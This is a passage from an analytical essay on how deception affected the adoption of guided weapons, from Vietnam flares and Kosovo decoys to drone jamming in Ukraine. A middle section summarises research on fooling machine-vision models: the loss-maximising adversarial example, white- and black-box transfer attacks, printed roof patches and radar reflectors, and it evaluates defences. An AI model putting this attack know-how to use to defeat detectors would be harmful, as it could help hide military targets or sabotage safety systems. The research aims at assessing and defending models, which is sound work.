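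Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War* gives North Vietnam's claim as 1,046 aircraft shot down in 5,800 launches, or about six missiles per aircraft. The same page lists 205 losses that the United States confirmed, which would raise the figure to about 28 missiles per aircraft. Each side had reasons to prefer its own number. American airmen may also have counted some missiles twice, since several crews could see the same launch.

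These ratios leave out the missiles' indirect effects. Pilots often flew low to avoid missiles, which put them within range of anti-aircraft guns, and North Vietnam credited guns with 60% of the aircraft it claimed to have shot down. Even missiles defeated by jamming could have contributed to those losses.

As the SA-2 became less effective, North Vietnam used far more of it. Its missile force grew from one battalion in 1965 to 25 in 1966 and 35–40 in 1968. Firings rose from about 30 a month in the first eleven months to 270 a month between July 1966 and October 1967. Some of this increase may have compensated for jamming, since a crew that expects most of its missiles to miss has a reason to fire more. But the bombing was also growing, and because the Soviet Union supplied the missiles, North Vietnam was not choosing between weapons on cost. The United States bought jamming pods and missiles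 that home on radars, and formed special crews to hunt the SA-2 batteries.

In June 1982, Israel tricked Syrian missile crews in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley into revealing their positions by flying drones towards them that looked like attacking jets on radar. The crews switched on their radars and fired, which also used up missiles that were ready to launch. Israeli aircraft and ground-launched weapons then destroyed most of the batteries within a day. Accounts differ on the number of drones and batteries, so no useful hit rate can be calculated. The drones also fooled people, since Syrian officers decided when to fire.

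Syria responded to the deception by acquiring more missiles. By early 1983 it had the longer-range Soviet SA-5, operated at first by Soviet crews. The US Navy bought decoys of the kind Israel had used and launched them over Iraq in 1991.

### Heat-seeking missiles and flares

An early heat-seeking missile has a single detector behind a spinning mirror and a reticle, a disc with a pattern of clear and opaque areas. As the pattern crosses the image of a hot engine, it breaks the light into pulses. The timing and strength of the pulses depend on where the image lies, so the electronics can calculate which way the mirror must turn to keep the engine in the centre.

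The same signal steers the missile. As *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* explains, the voltage that keeps the mirror on the target also drives the control surfaces, after amplification. The missile therefore turns at a rate proportional to the rotation of its line of sight to the target:

turn rate = *N* × rotation rate of the line of sight,

where *N* is typically between 3 and 5. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the missile and the aircraft are on a collision course. The seeker needs to know neither the range nor what the target is.

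A flare works because a simple seeker can't distinguish it from an engine. With two hot objects in view, the seeker points at roughly the average of their positions, weighted by brightness. If the flare is four times as bright as the engine, the seeker points four fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the aircraft leaves the seeker's narrow field of view and the missile follows the flare.

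Engineers responded with two-colour seekers, which compare brightness in two infrared bands. A perfect radiator at 2,000 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a burning flare, is about 4.5 times as bright at a wavelength of 2 micrometres as at 4. At 900 kelvin, closer to the temperature of hot engine metal, it is only about 0.6 times as bright. Real flares and engines are not perfect radiators, but their ratios differ enough for a seeker to reject many flares. Flare makers then changed their mixtures to bring the ratio closer to an engine's.

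A seeker can also treat a sudden jump in brightness as a sign of a flare, because a flare reaches full brightness in a fraction of a second, much faster than an engine normally brightens. The seeker then stops tracking for a moment and holds its course until the flare has dropped away.

That rule reportedly failed when the United States tried it on Soviet flares. The story is usually traced to John Manclark, who commanded the secret US Air Force squadron that flew Soviet fighters in the 1980s. He said the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile, ignored American flares but went for Soviet ones, which were dirty and burned unevenly. *The AIM-9 Sidewinder*, a discussion on a video-game forum, says the missile was another version, the AIM-9M, and that the Soviet flares brightened too slowly to trigger the rule.

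The evidence is weak, consisting of a recollection and some hearsay that disagree about the missile, with no published test results. But the failure is plausible, because the engineers had fitted their rule to the flares they had. In today's terms, the Soviet flares were out of distribution, although the seeker contained no trained model. The engineers needed samples of the enemy's flares, and without them a more sophisticated seeker would not necessarily have helped.

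Getting such samples was possible, at least for missiles. FTD (1974), a declassified report from the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, describes trials of standard American flares against Soviet Atoll and American Falcon missiles. The air force could learn from those trials whether its flares protected its aircraft, but to learn whether its missiles would work, it also had to test them against Soviet flares.

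Later imaging seekers use an array of detectors to form a picture, so software can compare shapes and movement as well as brightness. A small flare looks little like an aircraft with wings and a long exhaust plume. The US military adopted an imaging seeker in the AIM-9X, which entered service in 2003, almost half a century after the first Sidewinder. Air forces kept buying heat-seekers throughout that time, but flares helped make each generation more complicated than the last and gave buyers a reason to replace missiles that still flew well.

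### Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its army out of Kosovo. The army dispersed, hid its vehicles and put out dummies. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* described fake guns and painted roads. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) described a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) saw more decoys as the war went on.

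Pilots reported hitting mobile targets on 1,955 missions, according to CBS News (1999). NATO then tried to check each claim. For tanks and the self-propelled guns that resemble them, Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives this breakdown of 181 claims:

| What NATO concluded | Claims |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Hit accepted on other evidence | 67 |
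| Same hit reported more than once | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Could not be confirmed | 60 |

Decoys thus account for 5% of the tank claims. The US defense secretary and the country's most senior military officer reported 25 strikes on decoys across all types of vehicle and gun, a little over 1% of the pilots' claims (Cohen and Shelton, 2000). Both shares are minimums, because they include only the decoys that NATO identified. If all 60 unconfirmed tank claims were also strikes on decoys, the share for tanks would be 38%, but many of those bombs probably missed or hit something else.

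The 67 hits without a wreck led to a long dispute. *Newsweek* obtained a draft in which the team that had searched the ground listed 14 destroyed tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) replied that the team's job was to study how munitions had worked. The team had also arrived at least four weeks after the strikes, when the Yugoslav army had taken away whatever it could repair.

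John Barry of *Newsweek* answered in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). He wrote that 55% of the accepted hits had only one piece of evidence besides the pilot's report, and that for just over four in ten of those, the evidence was a flash seen by a satellite. A flash shows that a bomb exploded, but seldom shows what it hit. If Barry is right, more than a fifth of the accepted hits could have been on decoys or empty ground. The searchers also found no debris at most sites and no marks from dragging heavy vehicles. Stephen Aubin, who had written the magazine's article, replied that the single pieces of evidence were strong enough to remove doubt, and that NATO had video of Yugoslav transporters hauling equipment away.

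Barry and Aubin also disagreed about which weapons the pilots had used. Barry wrote that only 40 of the 956 munitions dropped on tanks were precision-guided. Aubin wrote that the US Air Force credited precision weapons with 81.7% of the tank kills, which would be 76 tanks. Forty weapons could hardly have destroyed 76 tanks, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

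Nearly everyone who produced a count had a stake in it. A Yugoslav general admitted to losing only 13 tanks but also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft. Rebecca Grant had worked on the analysis behind NATO's count as an Air Force consultant before she defended the count as rigorous and conservative in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). Under a regional arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 battle tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. That drop of nine is smaller than the 14 wrecked tanks NATO's team found, so the declarations don't settle how many were destroyed either.

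The larger difficulty in applying the Kosovo record to autonomous weapons is that the decoys mainly had to fool people. Pilots and controllers picked out the vehicles, often from around 15,000 feet and in poor weather. The record roughly shows how often human operators attack dummies under those conditions. A classifier might do better or worse under the same conditions.

Hiding probably protected more of the Yugoslav army than dummies did. But Cohen and Shelton stress that units hiding under trees and between houses could not manoeuvre like a normal army.

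After the war the Pentagon set aside more than $3.5 billion to act on its lessons, including $1.2 billion for precision munitions. Among these were about 11,000 kits that turn an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Such a bomb flies to a set of coordinates, so a decoy cannot draw it off course and can only fool whoever chose the coordinates. The Pentagon also paid for reconnaissance aircraft, including $390 million to speed up the Global Hawk drone program, and Cohen and Shelton called for sensors that could see through foliage and bad weather. The Pentagon ordered 7,600 more towed decoys, which an aircraft trails behind it to attract radar-guided missiles.

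The Pentagon was buying more guided weapons, better means of finding targets and more decoys of its own. It would have wanted most of these even if the Yugoslav army had used no decoys, because cloud had hampered the bombing on most days and stocks of the newest weapons had run low.

### Why orders kept coming

No government in these cases stopped buying a type of guided weapon because enemies had fooled such weapons in combat. This is fairly good evidence that vulnerability alone does not halt adoption, but several of the buyers had little choice. North Vietnam and Syria depended on what the Soviet Union would supply. Argentina's other way to attack British ships from the air was to fly over them and drop bombs, and it lost many aircraft doing so.

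Some buyers may also have known less than historians do now. The US Navy restricted access to Schulte's thesis until 2009, as the Center for Maritime Strategy points out, although the thesis drew largely on public sources. But Israel's success with chaff in 1973 was well known, and navies responded by buying both missiles and chaff launchers.

The simplest explanation is that a missile that often failed could still be worth buying. In Schulte's data, an average of 1.2 hits put a ship out of action. At the 26% hit rate against defended ships, an attacker would need to fire between four and five missiles to expect that many hits, compared with fewer than two if the crew did nothing. Even five missiles cost a small fraction of what a frigate does.

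## Controlled tests of fooling machine perception

When a heat-seeking missile's rule for rejecting flares failed, engineers could read the rule, but a trained classifier has no such rule to read. Its behaviour depends on numbers set during training, more than 60 million of them in one detector that researchers often attack, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment. Experiments let them change one thing at a time, which was impossible in combat over Vietnam or Kosovo. But most of the vehicles in these tests are ordinary cars, most of the trained models are civilian, and the tests don't take place in combat.

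### How small changes mislead a classifier

During training, software scores the model's error on each example with a number called the loss. It works out how the loss would change if each internal setting moved slightly, then moves the settings to lower it. An attacker can turn this calculation round by keeping the settings fixed and changing the image to raise the loss. Formally, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes

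*L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)

as large as possible, where *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss, with some limit on δ.

Small changes to an image can fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. A simple model might multiply each brightness value by a weight and add up the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight is 0.1 in size and the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the total moves by about 3. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by less than 0.06. Real networks are more complex, but they respond to small changes enough like this sum for the attack to work.

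Outdoors, an attacker has to change the scene because they can't edit the image's pixels. The usual method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a small area but can have any appearance. It has to work despite printing errors and changes in light, distance and viewing angle.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only send the model inputs and study its outputs. An enemy can rarely query a weapon's model even in this limited way, so it has to train a substitute model, design the attack against the substitute, and hope the attack also works on the weapon.

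Zhang and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, measured how much this knowledge helps. They trained a small network to sort thumbnail pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy. Then they attacked it five times by digitally altering every pixel in the pictures.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the internal settings | 8% |
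| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model removed most of its advantage over guessing. Stealing the whole model let an attacker lower accuracy by only another ten percentage points.

Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. Zhang and colleagues suspect that transfer was unusually easy here because the pictures were so alike that any substitute would closely resemble the original. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

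Two defences reduced accuracy. The first was to train three models, each on a third of the data, and keep two in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. Each model was weaker because it had less training data, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell to 10–12%. The second was to scramble the pixels before the model received them. This made the attacks less effective, but the model lost about 20% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

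Smith and Ingram argue that someone with access to the computers that run a model usually has easier ways to sabotage it than adversarial examples. That makes sense for a server in a guarded building, but a drone carries its model to the enemy, who might recover it if the drone fails to explode. Allied commanders had a similar fear that a dud shell would reveal the proximity fuze.

### A printed patch on a moving Jeep

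The rest of the RAND study examined a more military problem, a hypothetical search by American forces for a valuable enemy vehicle. The forces would use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, with AI to sort through the results. Zhang and colleagues asked only whether the enemy could hide the vehicle. They left out decoys, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference, so their conclusions do not cover dummies like those used in Kosovo.

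For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet. Digital versions of the patches had cut one detector's score for finding and naming objects, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.71 to 0.02, and another's from 0.45 to zero. The printed patches, up to four feet square, had far less effect. At about 100 feet, they could make a detector treat the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern, and the patches stopped working.

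Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a harsher assessment in the team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts seem to differ on what counts as working. The designers wanted a patch to fill with false detections and suppress detections of real objects nearby, and splitting a Jeep in two achieves neither aim.

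The paper also gives good reason to think that a better-prepared attacker would have done better. When the team photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector reported false objects in them, and a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The problem was probably size. The team had designed one patch, 160 pixels wide, on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so it represented a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. In a digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size was enough to make the attack fail. Designers can guard against this by resizing the patch at random while they optimise it. Hartnett and colleagues did so for only some of their patches, and it did not help.

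The patches were also a poor choice for hiding the vehicle that carried them. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster of false detections on a Jeep's roof would still alert the operator that something is there. They used the Jeep mainly because it made the patches easy to film against many backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that, to fool surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet and up to 250 kilometres away, an enemy would need patches the size of football fields, which no vehicle could carry. A self-guided drone flies much lower and ends its flight at the target, so their argument is less reassuring for terminal guidance.

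### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues had a second reason for doubting that a patch could hide a moving vehicle. Even if the patch worked in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. They thought a clever program could track the vehicle from those detections.

This figure assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, according to an endnote in their report. The chance of staying hidden for *t* seconds is then 0.99<sup>30*t*</sup>, or 37% for 3.3 seconds, 5% for ten seconds and about one in 70 million for a minute.

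But the pattern on the roof stays the same from one frame to the next, and the light and camera angle barely change in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that misleads the detector in one frame will probably mislead it in the next. Suppose the patch works or fails for ten seconds at a time, and fails in 1% of those periods. It still works in 99% of frames, but the detector now finds the vehicle only about once every 17 minutes. At the extreme, the patch could work throughout 99 flights and fail throughout the hundredth, in which case 99 out of 100 drones would never find the vehicle.

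Correlated errors can also help the drone. Tracking software often ignores an isolated detection to avoid chasing false alarms. If it needs two consecutive detections, independent errors would produce them only once every five or six minutes, on average. A patch with correlated errors would expose the vehicle rarely, but a ten-second failure would produce 300 detections in a row, enough for the software to track the vehicle.

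In the last few seconds of a drone's flight, the vehicle's crew would probably want rare failures. The drone's dive quickly changes the patch's angle and apparent size, which should break up some of the correlation. To find out how much, testers would have to film many separate approaches, because thousands of frames from one approach may amount to little more than one trial.

### Roof patches seen from 40 and 60 metres

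Three papers from 2026 report tests of printed patches on vehicles viewed from above. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars. Cameras viewed the cars from about 40 metres up in a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. In the street, the patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, whether the car was in sun or shade, parked or moving. In the car park, the three results were 21%, 51% and 75% of the normal level.

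A detector can still report a car after its confidence falls, because it typically reports any object with confidence above 0.5. If confidence starts at 0.9, reducing it to 34% of that value leaves about 0.31, so the detector misses the car, but reducing it to 75% leaves about 0.67, so the detector still reports it.

In computer tests, long patches on the ground around the car worked best, cutting confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, they left confidence at 43% in one test and 75% in another, a worse result than the roof patches achieved in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make ground patches less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

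Both cameras were above RAND's limit of 100 feet (30 metres), and the patches were smaller than the largest one on the Jeep, so the limit seems to have come from RAND's particular patches and cameras. This evidence may not be new, however, because Woo and Lee's table of field results cites a study that Du and colleagues presented in January 2022, eleven months before RAND published its report. The 7,351 frames also amount to only about five minutes of video at 25 frames a second.

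Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used the same type of detector as Woo and Lee and a similar street scene, so the two studies are not fully independent. They tested whether training could protect the detector. Their method blacks out the background of the training images, so that the model learns from the cars alone, and pastes random patterns onto the cars, so that it learns to ignore such patterns. They designed a patch to fool the original detector, printed it and fixed it to car roofs.

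| Detector | Confidence without patch | Confidence with printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| With extra training on local images | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| With the protective training | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The original detector missed the car almost completely. Extra training on local images did not bring confidence back above 0.5, but the protective training did. In digital tests, an attacker who knew about the protective training reduced confidence to 0.62, and to 0.48 with the most effective variant. The printed test did not include such an attacker, so the 0.75 confidence measured there may be optimistic. The protected detector also did worse on blurred images, which a moving camera can produce. Without any patch, its confidence on these images was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector with ordinary extra training.

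Wang and colleagues also tested a much smaller detector, small enough for a cheap drone. A patch designed against the large detector lowered the small one's confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55, even without the protective training. An enemy who guesses the wrong model may therefore lose much of the patch's effect, although the test covered only one pair of models.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found much weaker effects. They restricted their patches to colours that their printer could reproduce and simulated a two-metre patch on vehicle roofs. They tested it against a model that labels every pixel of an image. Seen from almost directly overhead, the patch succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19–30 metres, 18% at 30–40 metres, 7% at 40–50 metres and 4% at 50–63 metres. When each image pixel covers 5.6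 centimetres, the patch is only about 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages away its fine detail. The patch never worked at viewing angles more than 60 degrees from overhead.

The patches barely worked against four models that draw boxes around vehicles, as the detectors in the other two papers do. Shrestha and colleagues compared each patch with a plain decal of the same size, without the adversarial pattern. The patch never beat the plain decal by more than 2.6 percentage points, and the plain decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. Woo and Lee made a similar comparison on the computer, where a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, but their field results include no such control. Some of the effect they report outdoors may therefore come from covering the roof.

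Shrestha and colleagues then printed a patch, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. In 21 pairs of photographs taken at scaled heights within the simulated range, the patch never hid the vehicle. A patch with a true success rate of 13.3% would still have a 5% chance of failing all 21 times. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, so the test could not show whether printing had weakened the patch. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if each counts as one trial, the true rate could be as high as 35%.

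A patch that has to work on every vehicle, at every height, is also much less effective. On 24 test images, patches tailored to a single image always succeeded, while the general-purpose printable patch succeeded 42% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant in the field, because an attacker can't know in advance which image the drone will record.

None of the three papers tested a tracker or a model that steers a drone. Woo and Lee mention a 2024 study in which Long and colleagues used printable patches to disrupt software's ability to keep following the same object. The closest model to a vision-language model in these tests searches an image for whatever a written phrase describes. In simulation, printable patches defeated it 43% of the time when the phrase was "a car" and 41% when it was "a parked car". They defeated six models with fixed categories at rates from 2% to 78%, so handling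 language did not make this model unusually easy or hard to mislead. Steering raises further questions because a wrong reading can change the drone's course and therefore what its camera records next.

The new tests overturn part of RAND's conclusion. A printed patch small enough to fit on a car's roof can make a detector miss a real car from 40 metres up. But RAND's broader judgement that such attacks are less dangerous to military systems than academic papers imply still looks about right. The strongest results came from civilian cars, visible-light cameras and a detector design from 2018, and a modest change in training removed much of the effect. For a low-flying drone with one cheap camera and an unprotected model, though, the risk is greater than Zhang and colleagues suggested.

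### Radar reflectors, static and cardboard boxes

Zhang and colleagues also argued that an enemy often has simpler methods than adversarial examples. One is the corner reflector, a metal shape that sends radar waves straight back to their source. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, roughly six times that of a bundle of Window.

Researchers simulated radar reflectors in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture by combining echoes along the path of an aircraft. A detector trained to find and identify ten types of military vehicle scored 57% on a measure that combines both tasks. With a reflector on each vehicle, the score fell to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images containing reflectors, it scored 56%.

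The recovery is impressive, but the retrained model was tested on the same kind of reflector, in the same position, as in its training. Zhang and colleagues expected that larger or multiple reflectors could hide a vehicle completely. Even then, an analyst would see a bright spot and know where to look more closely.

In a test on speech, simple distortions fooled a speaker-identification program more often than an adversarial attack did. The program was right 82% of the time on recordings in Mandarin. Its accuracy fell to 70% under the adversarial attack, which adds barely audible noise, to 56% with ordinary static, and to 32% when the recording's sampling rate was lowered. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, reduced accuracy significantly. The comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. It does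 that well, and the research team used it to make a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But the effect disappeared when the team played the altered recording aloud and sent it by radio.

The best-known crude deception comes from a test by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells his account. For six days, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of a sensor while engineers trained it to detect people. On the seventh, the Marines tried to touch the sensor without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held up a stripped fir tree as cover. According to Phil Root, a DARPA official, the sensor detected none of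 the eight Marines.

The Marines did not need a computer or access to the model to fool the detector. It had been trained on people walking, so somersaults and moving boxes were outside its training distribution. The test involved one squad on one day, and some of the eight Marines shared a method, so it amounts to fewer than eight independent trials. The published story omits how often the sensor detected people who walked normally. Scharre also cautions that the result does not show what AI could do even by 2023. Engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data, and the Marines would then have needed a different method.

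### Training the weakness away

Much of the reassurance in these studies depends on retraining. Zhang and colleagues think an enemy can use a given adversarial attack only once if the other side discovers it, because a model can quickly learn from examples. But an attack that hides something leaves no obvious trace. The RAND team knew where every reflector was, whereas an armed force would first have to realise that its model was failing to detect vehicles.

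DARPA began its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences mostly stopped only the attacks their designers had in mind, and it wanted defences that would also work against attacks no one had seen yet. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox, a collection of photographs of real printed patches and a set of practice models for researchers. Attackers as well as defenders can use the toolbox, and Hartnett and colleagues used it to make the patches for the Jeep.

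By March 2024 the programme was winding down. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against altered sensor data and physical patches. Neither account gives a success rate for those defences. Even state-of-the-art defences could fail too often for use in a weapon, so Turek's claim does not settle whether GARD met its goal.

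Besides retraining, Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, but they warn against relying on a simple vote among the sensors. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, despite having cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of the person's movement, so it could not predict the collision in time to brake. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but an enemy could deliberately cause the same kind of failure in a military system that combines its sensors badly.

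### From success rates to combat

The success rate in these tests is usually the share of images in which a model missed a vehicle, but a buyer wants to know the share of attacks that fail. To estimate that from the test result, the buyer would need to know how many enemy vehicles carry a patch, from what height and angle the drones approach, and what a drone does after it loses its target. For example, if one vehicle in five carries a patch and the patch defeats half the attacks on those vehicles, it stops 10% of attacks overall.

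The effect of a patch also depends on when during an attack it starts to work. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the patch worked 4% of the time above 50 metres and 69% of the time below 30. A drone descending on a vehicle would probably find it while the patch was still too blurred to work, then risk losing it on the way down. If the drone then holds its course, it may still hit a parked vehicle, but if it starts searching again, it may attack something else. The average success rate over all heights would not distinguish between these outcomes.

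Published results are also a selective sample. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce some academic attacks and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked. Armed forces probably keep their own tests secret, including any on the models they use. Most experiments also end after one side acts, whereas an enemy can try a new pattern later.

Laboratory tests are better at comparing two systems than at predicting how either will perform in war. A detector trained one way kept its confidence at 0.75 under a patch that reduced the confidence of a detector trained another way to 0.38. This comparison is useful to a buyer because both detectors faced the same patch on the same street. The tests also clearly show that height and viewing angle are among the conditions that matter most.

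In combat, neither side can easily tell whether a deception worked. Some truck crews in Ukraine have painted stripes on their vehicles. A crew that then survives a drone attack does not know whether the paint, the weather or a faulty drone motor saved it, and the drone's operators may not know why it missed. The German navy misjudged its homing torpedo for months for much the same reason. A force that cannot identify its failures will not know what to retrain its models on.

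## What the war in Ukraine shows

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have jammed satellite navigation and radio on a large scale, and both have put image-recognition software on drones cheap enough to lose by the thousand. The war is the clearest case so far of vulnerability speeding up adoption, but the vulnerability that mattered most was in older technology, the satellite guidance and the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Russia has also tried to fool the image-recognition software, but the results are much harder to judge. Most of the available figures come from people who fly, sell or shoot down drones.

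### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

Signals from navigation satellites are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out over a wide area. Jamming made the American Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by GPS, much less accurate. Early in 2023 more than half of the Excaliburs that Ukraine fired hit their targets, but within months the share fell below 10%, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The table combines those assessments with what Ukrainian officials told the newspaper.

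| Weapon | Reported performance under jamming | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Hits fell from over 50% to under 10% | Ukraine stopped using it and the US stopped sending it |
| JDAM guided bomb | Missed by 65 feet to three quarters of a mile within weeks of its debut | Better receivers from May 2023, and Ukraine kept using it |
| HIMARS rockets | Can miss by 50 feet or more | Drones attack the jammers first |
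| GBU-39 small bomb | Nearly 90% hit | None needed |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile | Less affected, because it also matches the terrain to a stored map | None needed |

The fall in Excalibur's hit rate is less certain than it looks. Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer of the shells in the later months, and observers did not see where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that do not use GPS, became less accurate too, for reasons that remain unclear. Gunners also disliked Excalibur because each shot needed time-consuming calculations and programming.

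Even so, Ukraine's decision to abandon Excalibur is closer to outright rejection of a vulnerable weapon than anything in the combat record from 1967 to 1999. The obvious alternative was ordinary shells, which jamming does not affect. Jamming also led Ukraine's military command to ask its allies in January 2024 for M26 rockets, an unguided type that scatters small bombs over a wide area.

The JDAM stayed in use because engineers could improve it. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that a receiver can detect the direction of a jamming signal and ignore everything from that direction. The receiver needs signals from only four satellites and can often pick up more, so it can lose some and still work. Several jammers in different places can defeat this fix, and Russia strengthened its jamming in the summer of 2023. The bomb's hit rate was lowest that July,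 although it stayed above 60% for much of the year.

### Pilots and their radio links

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera feed. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives figures from six months with one Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas.

| Outcome | Share of flights |
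|---|---|
| Drone hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought the drone down | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |

Misses, crashes and flat batteries would account for most of the remaining 10%. If missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming also count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20% and 30%.

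Jamming and interference ended about 37% of the flights. Of the remaining 63 in every 100, 43 hit their targets, a rate of 68%. If those 37% would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, drones immune to radio trouble would have given this team roughly 1.6 times as many hits.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports a much larger gain, from a success rate of 10–20% for drones without autonomous navigation to 70–80% for drones with it. Ukrainian forces could then send one or two drones at a target instead of eight or nine. The study also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only if the starting rate is 20%. From 10%, it would be seven- to eightfold.

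On CSIS's middle figures, 15% of piloted drones and 75% of self-guided ones hit their targets, so a self-guided drone is cheaper per hit if it costs less than five times as much as a piloted one. For Jajcay's team, the limit would have been about 1.6 times. CSIS based its figures on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not on a trial of both kinds of drone against the same targets, and it counts landing within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. Manufacturers also have a reason to compare their product with a poor pilot. CSIS's range of 70–80% for self-guided drones is still fairly close to the 68% implied by Jajcay's flights, so the two sources disagree mainly about how badly piloted drones do.

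Jajcay advised NATO armies to invest in mortars first, and in higher-quality loitering munitions for the rare targets that need precision, but did not conclude that they should buy autonomous systems. Most of the team's flights struck targets that another weapon had already hit, and fewer than 10% did something that no other weapon could have done. An FPV flight cost about $500, compared with less than $100 for a mortar shell.

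### Cable, cameras and terminal guidance

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it and carries the pilot's commands and the video. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and hills and buildings no longer block the signal. But the cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back. Jajcay reported in 2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that several pilots resisted using cable drones.

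The price may help to explain their reluctance. If cable doubles the cost of a flight and prevents only radio failures, it saves money only when those failures affect more than half of all flights. Jajcay's team was losing 37% of its flights to them. At $500 a flight and a 43% hit rate, each hit cost about $1,160. With cable, at $1,000 a flight and a 68% hit rate, each hit would have cost about $1,470. On a stretch of front where jammers were always on, cable would have been much cheaper per hit.

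Fibre-optic cable also keeps a person in control of the drone until impact, so the quickest large-scale response to jamming protected the pilot's link rather than replacing the pilot. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russian developers worked on fibre-optic drones in parallel with image recognition, probably to avoid waiting for it to mature. Fibre-optic drones began causing Ukraine serious trouble in mid-2024. The same institute's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* described footage of a Chinese-made cable 50 kilometres long.

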